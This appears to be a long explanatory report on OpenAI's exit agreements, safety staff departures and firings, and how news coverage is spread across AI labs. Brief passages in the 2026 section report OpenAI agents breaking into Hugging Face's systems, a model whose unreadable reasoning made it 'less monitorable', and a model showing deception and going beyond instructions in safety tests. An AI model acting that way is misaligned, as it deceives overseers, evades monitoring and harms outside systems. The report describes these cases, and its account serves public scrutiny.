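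Even former employees on good terms with OpenAI could sell less equity than current staff. In at least two tender offers, the limit was $2 million for former employees and $10 million for current ones. At those limits, a current employee with $10 million of equity could sell it all in one round, but a former employee with the same amount would need five, and OpenAI had held only three since 2021. OpenAI would exclude anyone who left for a competitor from the official round and arrange a separate sale for them. The company said that everyone in a tender offer had to receive the same financial information, which it did not want competitors to see.

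OpenAI's main defence was that it had never cancelled any vested equity. This may well be true, but the clause could still have been effective, because OpenAI had no need to cancel the equity of staff who gave in to the threat.

### Why lawyers doubted the contracts

Several lawyers thought that OpenAI would have struggled to enforce the agreements. A contract normally requires each side to give something, called consideration, but OpenAI was offering equity that the employee had already earned. Staff had also agreed in advance to sign a general release, and few would have expected that to include lifelong silence. A lawyer quoted by Mowshowitz objected that contract law does not permit such surprises.

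OpenAI could argue that the equity had been conditional from the start, because staff had received their units under an agreement that required a release acceptable to the company. Another lawyer, who drafted such contracts for employers, told Mowshowitz before reading Piper's article that most of this was standard practice and that anyone who receives equity should expect a non-disparagement clause. But even this lawyer thought that seven days was far too short and that a release of claims should not become a ban on criticism.

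The threat to cancel equity was the weakest part legally. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that it was "egregious and unusual". Control over tender offers was more ordinary. Doug Brayley, a partner at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be playing hardball but that private companies generally have a lot of discretion over resales. This may be why OpenAI switched from threatening to cancel equity to threatening to restrict its sale when an employee hired a lawyer.

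A contract can keep people quiet even if it may not be enforceable. An employee who wanted to challenge this one had to go to private arbitration in San Francisco, where the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees. OpenAI would control the units in the meantime. Few people would risk $2 million on a challenge, even if a lawyer thought the contract was unenforceable.

### The reversal

On the day of the second article, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a regular staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). That evening, in a fuller statement to Vox, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from those they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers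 From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company wrote to former staff on May 23 that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit papers.

In a mutual agreement, OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Keeping these agreements was arguably reasonable, since both sides had gained something, but employees with enough bargaining power to get one were probably senior and may have had the most to tell. OpenAI did not say how many mutual agreements there were. It still kept the exception for them at the end of July, when it answered questions from a group of senators, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024).

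The legal force of the release was also uncertain. The original contract could be changed only by a signed document, but OpenAI had sent emails. It told some former employees that it was releasing them from the ban on criticism, and others that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. OpenAI could later have changed its intentions, although it would have had trouble explaining to an arbitrator or the press why it was suing someone after sending such a message.

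Outsiders could not easily tell who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a list of former staff, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but at first found only five who had publicly reported their release. It suggested that OpenAI had not written to everyone. One former employee offered another explanation in the comments, saying that the release email lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret. Announcing the release would therefore have broken the contract, and the employee had to ask the personnel department for permission.

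The silence also had causes that OpenAI's reversal did not address. Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI and led research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, said the fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. She had not realised that OpenAI could take her equity or stop her from selling it. She considered ordinary confidentiality agreements a bigger obstacle, because they cover almost anything an employee learns at work. She also said that AI companies can be less willing to collaborate with critics, or can make life harder for the critics' colleagues.

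It was still unclear who could sell their equity. In late May a former employee asked OpenAI whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers, and had received no answer when CNBC published its report on June 11. Within two weeks OpenAI had changed its tender offer rules too. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), current and former staff would have the same sales limit, people who had joined competitors could take part, and OpenAI would no longer enforce the buyout clause. Current staff would still come first if sellers offered more units than investors wanted. OpenAI also left open whether former staff could join the rounds in which employees donate equity to charity and receive a tax benefit.

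The new rules appear to have lasted at least until the next tender offer. That December, Fortune (2024) noted that even Dario Amodei and other Anthropic leaders might be able to sell any OpenAI equity they still held.

### Why OpenAI gave way

OpenAI made each concession within days or weeks of a disclosure. It promised not to cancel equity in response to the first article, released former staff in response to the leaked documents, and introduced the new sales rules shortly after CNBC's report. Altman and Kwon said the company was already fixing the agreements, and it may have been, but nobody outside the company had seen any sign of it.

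The reporting on the exit agreements had more effect than most reporting on OpenAI, partly because it was harder for the company to dispute. During the board crisis, readers had to choose between unnamed people's accounts of private conversations. With the exit agreements, they could read the paragraph and see who had signed it. Reasonable people disagree about how cautious an AI company should be, but this fault was specific, and hardly anyone defended taking back pay that staff had already earned.

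The remedy was also easy for OpenAI, which lost no revenue and delayed no product by giving up a power it said it had never used. Refusing would have been harder, because every current employee would leave one day and many had most of their wealth in the company. One employee who resigned in early June wrote on OpenAI's internal message system that their trust in the leadership was "completely broken", and asked Altman how he expected people to trust him with artificial general intelligence. By contrast, a report that OpenAI had tested a model too hastily would threaten far fewer employees, and acting on it could mean postponing a launch.

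### What former staff did next

Eleven people from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind signed the June 4, 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that existing whistleblower protections were too narrow, because they mostly cover illegal acts and many of the dangers of AI are not yet subject to any law.

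The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. Companies should not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested equity. They should provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They should let staff discuss such concerns openly as long as trade secrets are protected. If these channels fail, companies should not retaliate against people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks.

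The fourth principle goes furthest, since it would permit someone to break a confidentiality agreement. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signatories, separated trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from the much larger body of confidential information, such as internal discussions about safety. This distinction makes the principle less drastic, because a company could protect its trade secrets without hiding all its other confidential information. Someone would still have to decide whether the other channels had really failed, and the signatories left that open in the letter.

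OpenAI's reversal probably made it easier for people to sign, but it can't fully explain why they did. Kokotajlo had never accepted the ban on criticism, and the two DeepMind signatories needed no release from OpenAI. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, as did two who had left, so the ban was evidently not their only worry.

Whistleblowers also filed a formal complaint about the contracts in June with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, and wrote to its chairman on July 1. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) revealed the letter on July 13. The newspaper had obtained it from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and seek the company's consent before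 disclosing information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to inspect every such contract, have OpenAI inform past and present staff of their rights, and fine the company for each improper agreement.

The leaked release supports only part of this. It makes employees give up any money they might receive for helping a government investigation, but it explicitly allows them to file complaints with federal agencies and give them information without asking OpenAI first. The complaint covered employment contracts as well as exit papers, so the demand for consent may have come from another of those documents. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

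Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the lawyers wrote on behalf of "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers, so the public could not tell how many there were or whether they still worked at OpenAI. The complaint therefore does not necessarily show former staff using their new freedom. The Post could not establish whether the SEC had opened an investigation.

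The complaint prompted more questions from Congress. On August 1, Grassley (2024) asked Altman for copies of the revised agreements and for how many times since 2023 staff had asked permission to disclose information to federal authorities. Altman replied on X the same day, saying that in May OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). His statement went further than some of the emails supported, and it left out the exception for mutual agreements.

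In April 2025, twelve former employees went further by submitting a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They opposed the company's plan, later revised, to remove the nonprofit's control over the business, and argued that this would betray the mission OpenAI had used to recruit them. Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright had also signed the open letter the year before, but this time all the signatories gave their names. If the old exit agreement had still been in force, anyone who had signed it might have lost their equity for publicly attacking the company's plans.

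## What has reporting on departing safety staff shown?

In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems, resigned within days of each other. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman six months earlier, left with a friendly message saying he was confident OpenAI would build safe artificial general intelligence. Jan Leike criticized the company publicly, writing on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team (Goldman 2024).

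Leike criticized OpenAI under his own name, so its leaders could not dismiss him as an anonymous source with a grudge. Altman first replied that "he's right we have a lot more to do", as quoted by The Blaze. In a longer post, Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and described a different approach to safety, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future models. Neither reply mentioned computing power.

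### The promise of 20%

OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and researchers need enough of it to run their larger experiments. Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to this amount.

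About six anonymous sources who knew the superalignment team's work told Kahn that OpenAI set each team's budget every quarter and that researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. Executives routinely rejected the superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

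The six were probably not independent of each other, because a team of about 25 people would have discussed a shortage like this. But five said the problem got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while one said it had existed from the beginning. This disagreement makes it less likely that they coordinated their accounts. It also leaves open whether OpenAI was punishing the team for Sutskever's vote or had never made it a priority.

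The promise was vague. One source said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and owed the team 20 of them over four years. At an even pace, the team would have received a little over 4 units in the roughly ten months it existed. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, the New Yorker in April 2026 put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of the same total, the team got less than half of what even this modest reading of the promise required. OpenAI could still have kept its promise by providing most of the computing power in the fourth year, but it dissolved the team within the first year.

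Kahn's story is among the most informative about the safety staff's departures because it compares OpenAI's public promise with what happened, so readers can see that the company fell short of it without knowing why anyone resigned.

### How many people left

By the end of May, OpenAI had announced a new Safety and Security Committee to advise its board, Fortune (2024) reported, but researchers kept leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, said in an August interview for Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. Those who had left included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up".

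OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach to risk, but it did not offer a different number. Kokotajlo's count was an estimate by a critic who had left four months earlier, and it depended on his judgment of which employees belonged to the group. It left out people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

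In October 2024, Miles Brundage resigned as OpenAI's senior adviser on its readiness for artificial general intelligence and announced that the company was breaking up the AGI Readiness team and moving its remaining members to other groups. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, and neither was the world, but he also said that he wanted to publish more freely. It was the second team concerned with the long-term dangers of AI that OpenAI had closed in just over five months. The closures show that OpenAI no longer wanted to organise the work in that way. They are weaker evidence that it did less of the work, which would depend on how many people and how much computing power the other groups devoted to it.

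### The autumn of 2026

The next large group of stories came after July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research examine some of its records, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On September 1, The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, an exclusive about OpenAI's forthcoming model. Astra did part of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read, which could make misbehaviour harder to detect. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, warned that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Tech Brew.

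Several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They said the company had limited the technique so that people could still follow the model's reasoning, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. Their objection was partly fair, since several of the experts Kahn consulted were less worried about Astra than about competitors taking the technique further. But when OpenAI released the model on September 3, it acknowledged that Astra was "less monitorable", as Senator Richard Blumenthal noted in a letter to Altman (Blumenthal, 2026). The concern The Information reported was therefore real, though its size was disputed.

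The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the media that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions. Jain had also spoken to the Journal by name, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), so readers had a named executive's account within hours. The story reflected both well and badly on OpenAI, because the company had built a model it considered unsafe and its safety staff had been able to stop the release.

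Three days later the Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Sinkewicz (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that the Journal did not name its sources. At least four other outlets then published stories based on the Journal's, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Journal did not name the researchers in the first version of its story but later, citing anonymous sources, identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

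OpenAI told the Journal that three people had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", but did not say what the information was. The accusation and their names were public for a week before readers saw a reply from them.

### Two accounts of the firings

The researchers answered on October 8 with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers, which they also posted on X. OpenAI replied publicly the next day. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The table combines the letter, the researchers' posts and OpenAI's statements, as reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI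 whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

| Question | The three researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did they lose their jobs? | They spoke up about safety or worked with outside researchers, and OpenAI's reasons were a pretext | Each broke policies on sensitive information more than once |
| Did they leak? | They never gave confidential information to outsiders, and they did not leak the Astra concerns to The Information | They mishandled sensitive information, which OpenAI has not described |
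| Was contact with outside evaluators the problem? | Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them so | The misconduct went beyond work with an evaluator |
| Will outside evaluation continue? | They fear OpenAI will cut it back | OpenAI remains committed to it and agrees with their recommendations |

Wang's case is different from the other two. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. This explains why she could open the inbox, but it does not show whether she opened it after she no longer had a reason to. If she did, most employers would object, whatever her views on safety.

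Korbak's and Balesni's cases are harder to judge because talking to outsiders was part of their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the letter described in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). METR, which might have known what it received, declined to comment to NPR.

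According to a more specific allegation reported later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Greenblatt, who was then still at Redwood. Disappearing messages are common among people who care about privacy, and using them does not show that anyone shared a secret. But they also remove evidence that could have cleared the researchers. An employer investigating a leak would reasonably find that worrying, especially a few months after a serious security failure.

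The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may still have enforced it more strictly against them because their contacts with outsiders were inconvenient. To tell strict enforcement from retaliation, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules, such as product staff who used disappearing messages for work. On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

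OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. In April 2024 The Information published *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of the researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said on a podcast that the supposed leak was a safety planning document, which he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comment. He had also declined to sign the employees' letter supporting Altman. Mowshowitz, summarizing the interview in *OpenAI #8*, warned readers that this was only one side of the story. OpenAI has said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised did not lead to his dismissal. His account closely resembles Balesni's, and there are at least two possible explanations. OpenAI may use leak rules against critics, or safety researchers may be unusually likely to break those rules because their work depends on outside advice.

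### What a departure proves

Researchers may leave a lab in protest, but they may also have lost their jobs, accepted better offers or wanted a change. Reporters tend to present departures as protests, the most interesting of these explanations. Kokotajlo's departure is convincing as a protest because he gave up valuable equity rather than promise not to criticise OpenAI, and few people would do that for show. Schulman's is less convincing. He joined Anthropic to concentrate on making AI systems behave as people intend, but said publicly that he was not leaving because OpenAI had failed to support that work. Kokotajlo's count includes both kinds of departure, and he admitted that he could not speak for everyone's reasons.

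Leike also moved to Anthropic, within two weeks of resigning. Someone who thinks an employer neglects safety has good reason to join a competitor that promises to take it more seriously, so the move does not make his criticism insincere. But Anthropic also offered him a senior job. Readers can't tell how much each motive mattered, and Leike might not have been able to tell either.

A change of role within a company can also look like a departure. In 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of the OpenAI team responsible for catastrophic risks, had "quietly stepped down" weeks earlier. He had announced on LinkedIn that he was now an intern at OpenAI and was glad to be building things again after years in management. The change was worth reporting because it left an important safety team without its leader, but nothing in his announcement suggested he was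 protesting.

Dismissals are especially difficult to report on because both sides have an interest in how they are explained. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to a summary on the website of the radio station KFGO. The same week, a researcher resigned over ChatGPT's advertising and explained why in an essay for the New York Times. The essay is good evidence of the researcher's motive, but the public evidence about why the executive was fired is limited to a disputed allegation and the fact that the firing followed her objection.

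Reporters also rarely know how many people would have left anyway. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 14 of 30 safety researchers, or 47%, left in roughly eight months. If a fifth of them normally left each year, about four would have left in that time. At least 56 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, or about 7%, left in the ten months after the employees' letter. The safety researchers seem to have left much faster than their colleagues.

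But the 7% is a minimum, since many departures go unnoticed, while those of well-known safety researchers at OpenAI rarely do. The number of new hires also matters. OpenAI had just dissolved the team that many of the departing safety staff belonged to, and people often leave after a reorganisation even when they have no moral objection to it. A better comparison would be with other research teams of similar size that OpenAI reorganised that year, and with safety teams at other labs, but none of the labs publishes those figures. The count is good evidence that something unusual happened to OpenAI's safety staff in 2024, but it doesn't show how many of them left in protest.

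The people who talk to reporters are also unlikely to be representative. Someone who leaves on good terms has little reason to give an interview, so complaints are overrepresented. But Kahn's sources in 2024 asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or vested equity, and others with the same fears presumably said nothing. Silence could therefore mean satisfaction or fear. These biases work in opposite directions, but nobody knows how large they are, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

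### Departures from other labs

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, wrote on X on September 8 that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Coxon, who was not on the safety staff, had spent three years at the two companies working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, according to *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026).

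Key staff still working at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, considered this the main difference from earlier resignations. Their support is useful evidence because they had no departure to justify. Coxon's posts drew enormous coverage but contained few new facts. They were mostly a judgement about where the industry was heading, and revealed less about Anthropic's conduct than Kahn's story about computing power had revealed about OpenAI's.

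Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, also resigned that February, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril". The letter spread widely too, though Sharma made few specific allegations against the company.

The best-known departure from Google is Geoffrey Hinton's. A pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, he left in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Hinton said Google had acted responsibly. His reputation brought worldwide coverage, but the stories were about AI in general rather than Google. Staff at Google DeepMind have attracted less attention. Two people from the lab signed the June 2024 letter on the right to warn, but Platformer called the signatories "the OpenAI whistleblowers" in its headline.

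Three members of xAI's small safety team announced their departures shortly before a scandal in early 2026, when users were asking the company's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. CNN reported the departures in a story about the images. The three had not publicly explained why they left, so a reporter could say little more than that the timing looked bad. Three is far fewer than OpenAI's 30 researchers, but on such a small team they may have been a large part of xAI's capacity to prevent this kind of misuse. The amount of coverage is therefore a poor guide to how much a departure matters. OpenAI's former staff have been more willing to explain why they left, which has given reporters something to investigate.

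### Do the firings frighten sources?

The fired researchers wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Wang told OpenAI's remaining staff on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

OpenAI rejected this. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and a research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. OpenAI said in its public statement, quoted by CBS News in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), that it had carried out "a thorough investigation". The company also has an obvious interest in secrecy, because details of how it trains or secures its models could help competitors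 and hackers, and even a well-meaning employee can send them to the wrong person. If a lab could never fire a safety researcher for mishandling information, it would have a serious security problem.

But OpenAI can protect information without leaving its staff to guess what is forbidden. It said only that three people mishandled sensitive information, so anyone who regularly talks to outsiders may wonder whether they have done the same. A more specific reason, such as reading an executive's email, would give employees who don't do that little to worry about. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in public, but Korbak says it gave him no details in private either, and if he is right, privacy can't explain the vagueness.

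The researchers' claim is hard to test because nobody can count the conversations that fear prevented. Some staff evidently still talked, since details of the phone checks reached the press about three weeks after the firings. But those details supported OpenAI's side at least as much as the researchers', so they may have come from people with the company's approval. They are weak evidence of whether a worried engineer would still call a reporter.

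Before the firings, AI researchers had become much more open. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a public letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Two years earlier, all four OpenAI employees who signed the letter on the right to warn did so anonymously. If far fewer current OpenAI staff sign the next such letter, that would support the researchers' claim, although staff might also decline because they disagree with the letter or think letters achieve little.

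People who talk to evaluators may become more cautious before those who talk to reporters do. The three were in trouble over contacts with safety researchers, and OpenAI has not publicly accused them of speaking to the press. Reporters would still be affected, because organisations such as METR publish findings under their own names, with enough technical detail for other experts to check. If OpenAI's staff tell evaluators less, reporters will have to rely more on anonymous employees, whose claims are harder to check and who have more to lose.

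## How concentrated is coverage on OpenAI, and why?

News outlets covered OpenAI more than any other AI company in both 2025 and the first half of 2026, but its lead over Anthropic shrank from more than five to one to about five to four. Those figures cover all AI news, from product launches to court cases, and nobody appears to have published a count of exposés about each company. Reporters probably do investigate OpenAI much more than its rivals, as is commonly assumed, but figures on overall coverage don't establish this.

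### The counts

One of the broadest counts comes from CARMA, which sells media monitoring to corporate communications departments. For *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, CARMA examined 12,000 articles from 500 large outlets in 37 markets and found that OpenAI had 22% of company-level coverage in 2025 and Anthropic had 4%. Among products, ChatGPT had 36%, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek 19%, Google's Gemini 11% and Anthropic's Claude 4%. Among AI leaders, Altman had 33%, Musk 27% and Anthropic's Dario Amodei 4%.

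These three sets of percentages have different bases. The company figures are shares of the coverage of companies, the leader figures are shares of the coverage of leaders, and CARMA describes the ChatGPT figure as the share of all AI coverage that features the product. The 36% and the 22% therefore do not show that ChatGPT received more attention than OpenAI, and averaging them would make no sense.

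Anthropic's share of coverage rose sharply in 2026. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) repeated CARMA's count for January to June, using 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets. OpenAI had 21% of coverage, Anthropic 17% and Google 16%. Amodei's share of the coverage of leaders rose from 4% to 17%, while Altman's fell to 28%, just behind Musk's 30%.

The shares of the fifteen companies in the 2026 count add up to 100%, so they measure how attention was divided among those companies, not how many articles mentioned OpenAI. If the average article named two of the companies, OpenAI would have appeared in about 42% of articles. The sample is also small, at about two articles per outlet per month, and Sanchis does not explain how CARMA chose them. The 2026 count included more markets than the 2025 one, which could explain a small change in a company's share but is unlikely to explain a 13-point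 rise. Medianet, an Australian media-monitoring company, also saw mentions of Claude surge in Australia in February 2026.

The public relations trade site Everything-PR reached a different conclusion about the same months. Its *AI Company Communications Study 2026* (2026) used data from February to April and described OpenAI's press coverage as several times larger than Anthropic's. But Everything-PR published no article count to support this, so CARMA's figures are better evidence. Neither source covers the second half of the year, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and Anthropic sold shares to the public.

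In an academic count, Google received almost as much coverage as OpenAI. Finke and Casper (2026) collected news stories for *Corporate Loyalty*, which tests whether chatbots play down their own makers' scandals. They searched the New York Times and the most popular daily links on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, from April 2024 to April 2026. An AI model then matched each item to the company it most concerned and scored how badly it might damage that company's reputation. The table compares their results with CARMA's.

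| Company | CARMA's share of company coverage, January to June 2026 | Finke and Casper's items, April 2024 to April 2026 | Average reputational risk, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21% | 775 | 3.7 |
| Google | 16% | 755 | 3.9 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 405 | 2.9 |
| Meta | 4% | 419 | 5.0 |
| xAI | 6% | 99 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek | 2% | 99 | 2.5 |

Google's and Meta's counts are probably too high for a comparison of AI labs, because Finke and Casper included Times articles tagged with either company's name, some of which may be about search engines or social media. This could explain why Meta has slightly more items than Anthropic but less than a quarter of Anthropic's share in CARMA's count. Anthropic's figure may also be high, because programmers choose what rises on Hacker News and many of them use Anthropic's coding tools. Even so, OpenAI had nearly twice as many items as Anthropic over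 the two years.

### A mention is not scrutiny

An article about a bank giving its staff ChatGPT adds as much to OpenAI's share of coverage as Kelsey Piper's report on the company's exit agreements, and there are far more articles of the first kind. In 2025, CARMA rated 57% of AI coverage as positive, and 69% of the coverage of AI investment. Of the coverage that discussed uses of AI, 44% concerned automating work or supporting decisions.

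Coverage has since become harsher, according to Sanchis, with positive coverage falling to 47% in the first half of 2026 and negative coverage rising from 13% to 28%. But negative coverage is not necessarily investigative. A reporter can write a damaging article from a lawsuit or a regulator's press release without finding out anything new. And an exposé can be fairly favorable to the company, as when the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI's safety staff had stopped the release of a model.

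Much AI coverage does not examine the technology's effects. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used an AI model to check 31,252 articles from six countries, published between 2022 and 2024, for descriptions of any effect of an AI system on people or society, good or bad, and found none in a third of them.

Reporters also get much of their material from the industry. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined three months of New York Times AI coverage from early 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. An engineer who criticises an employer would still count towards the 67%, so the figure doesn't measure how many sources favoured the industry. But most people who speak for a technology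 company do so with its approval. Executives made up 55% of the commentators in CARMA's 2026 count.

This pattern is older than ChatGPT. In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. It reported in *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* that nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, six times as many as relied on government. Rasmus Nielsen, then the institute's director, made the same criticism after ChatGPT appeared, writing in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that reporting "often takes claims at face value".

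Some researchers consider this too harsh. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage from 2020 to 2023 in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. They found more tension and doubt than the usual complaint about hype suggests, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Magalhães still thought that journalists had served the large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable. Articles that are pessimistic about AI's future may also reveal nothing about the companies building it.

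Multiplying each company's number of items by its average reputational risk score roughly weights coverage by how damaging it is. OpenAI's weighted total is about 2.4 times Anthropic's, compared with 1.9 times by number of items alone. Google's weighted total is slightly higher than OpenAI's, and xAI's rises from an eighth of OpenAI's to a fifth. Damaging coverage therefore seems to fall on several large companies, at least when it includes lawsuits, product failures and political rows.

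### Coverage in proportion to size

OpenAI might get the most coverage simply because it is bigger than most of its rivals. One test is to divide each company's share of coverage by its share of revenue or users. A result above 1 means the company gets more coverage than expected for its size.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the easiest companies to compare, because Google and Meta do not report their AI labs' revenue separately. They also earn most AI startup revenue, according to the headline of The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 21% of CARMA's company coverage and Anthropic received 17%. OpenAI therefore had 55% of their combined 38%.

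In April 2026, Everything-PR put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $25 billion and Anthropic's at about $30 billion, which gave OpenAI 45% of their combined revenue. OpenAI's share of coverage, 55%, was about 1.2 times its share of revenue. The other rows of the table repeat the calculation with later revenue figures, Sensor Tower's estimates of the market for AI assistants (reported in Nolan, 2026, *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end*), and Everything-PR's estimate that OpenAI had about 20 times as many consumers as Anthropic.

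| Measure of size | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's coverage divided by size | Anthropic's coverage divided by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, April 2026 | $25 billion | $30 billion | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Annualised revenue, summer 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Share of the AI assistant market, May 2026 | 46.4% | 10.3% | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Consumers, early 2026 | 20 | 1 | 0.6 | 9.4 |

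OpenAI's share of coverage is larger than its share of revenue but much smaller than its share of consumer use. Anthropic's share of coverage is far larger than its share of consumer use. Even in 2025, when OpenAI had five and a half times Anthropic's coverage, its lead in users was probably larger. Google also gets more coverage than OpenAI relative to its share of the assistant market, although some of that coverage must concern its other businesses.

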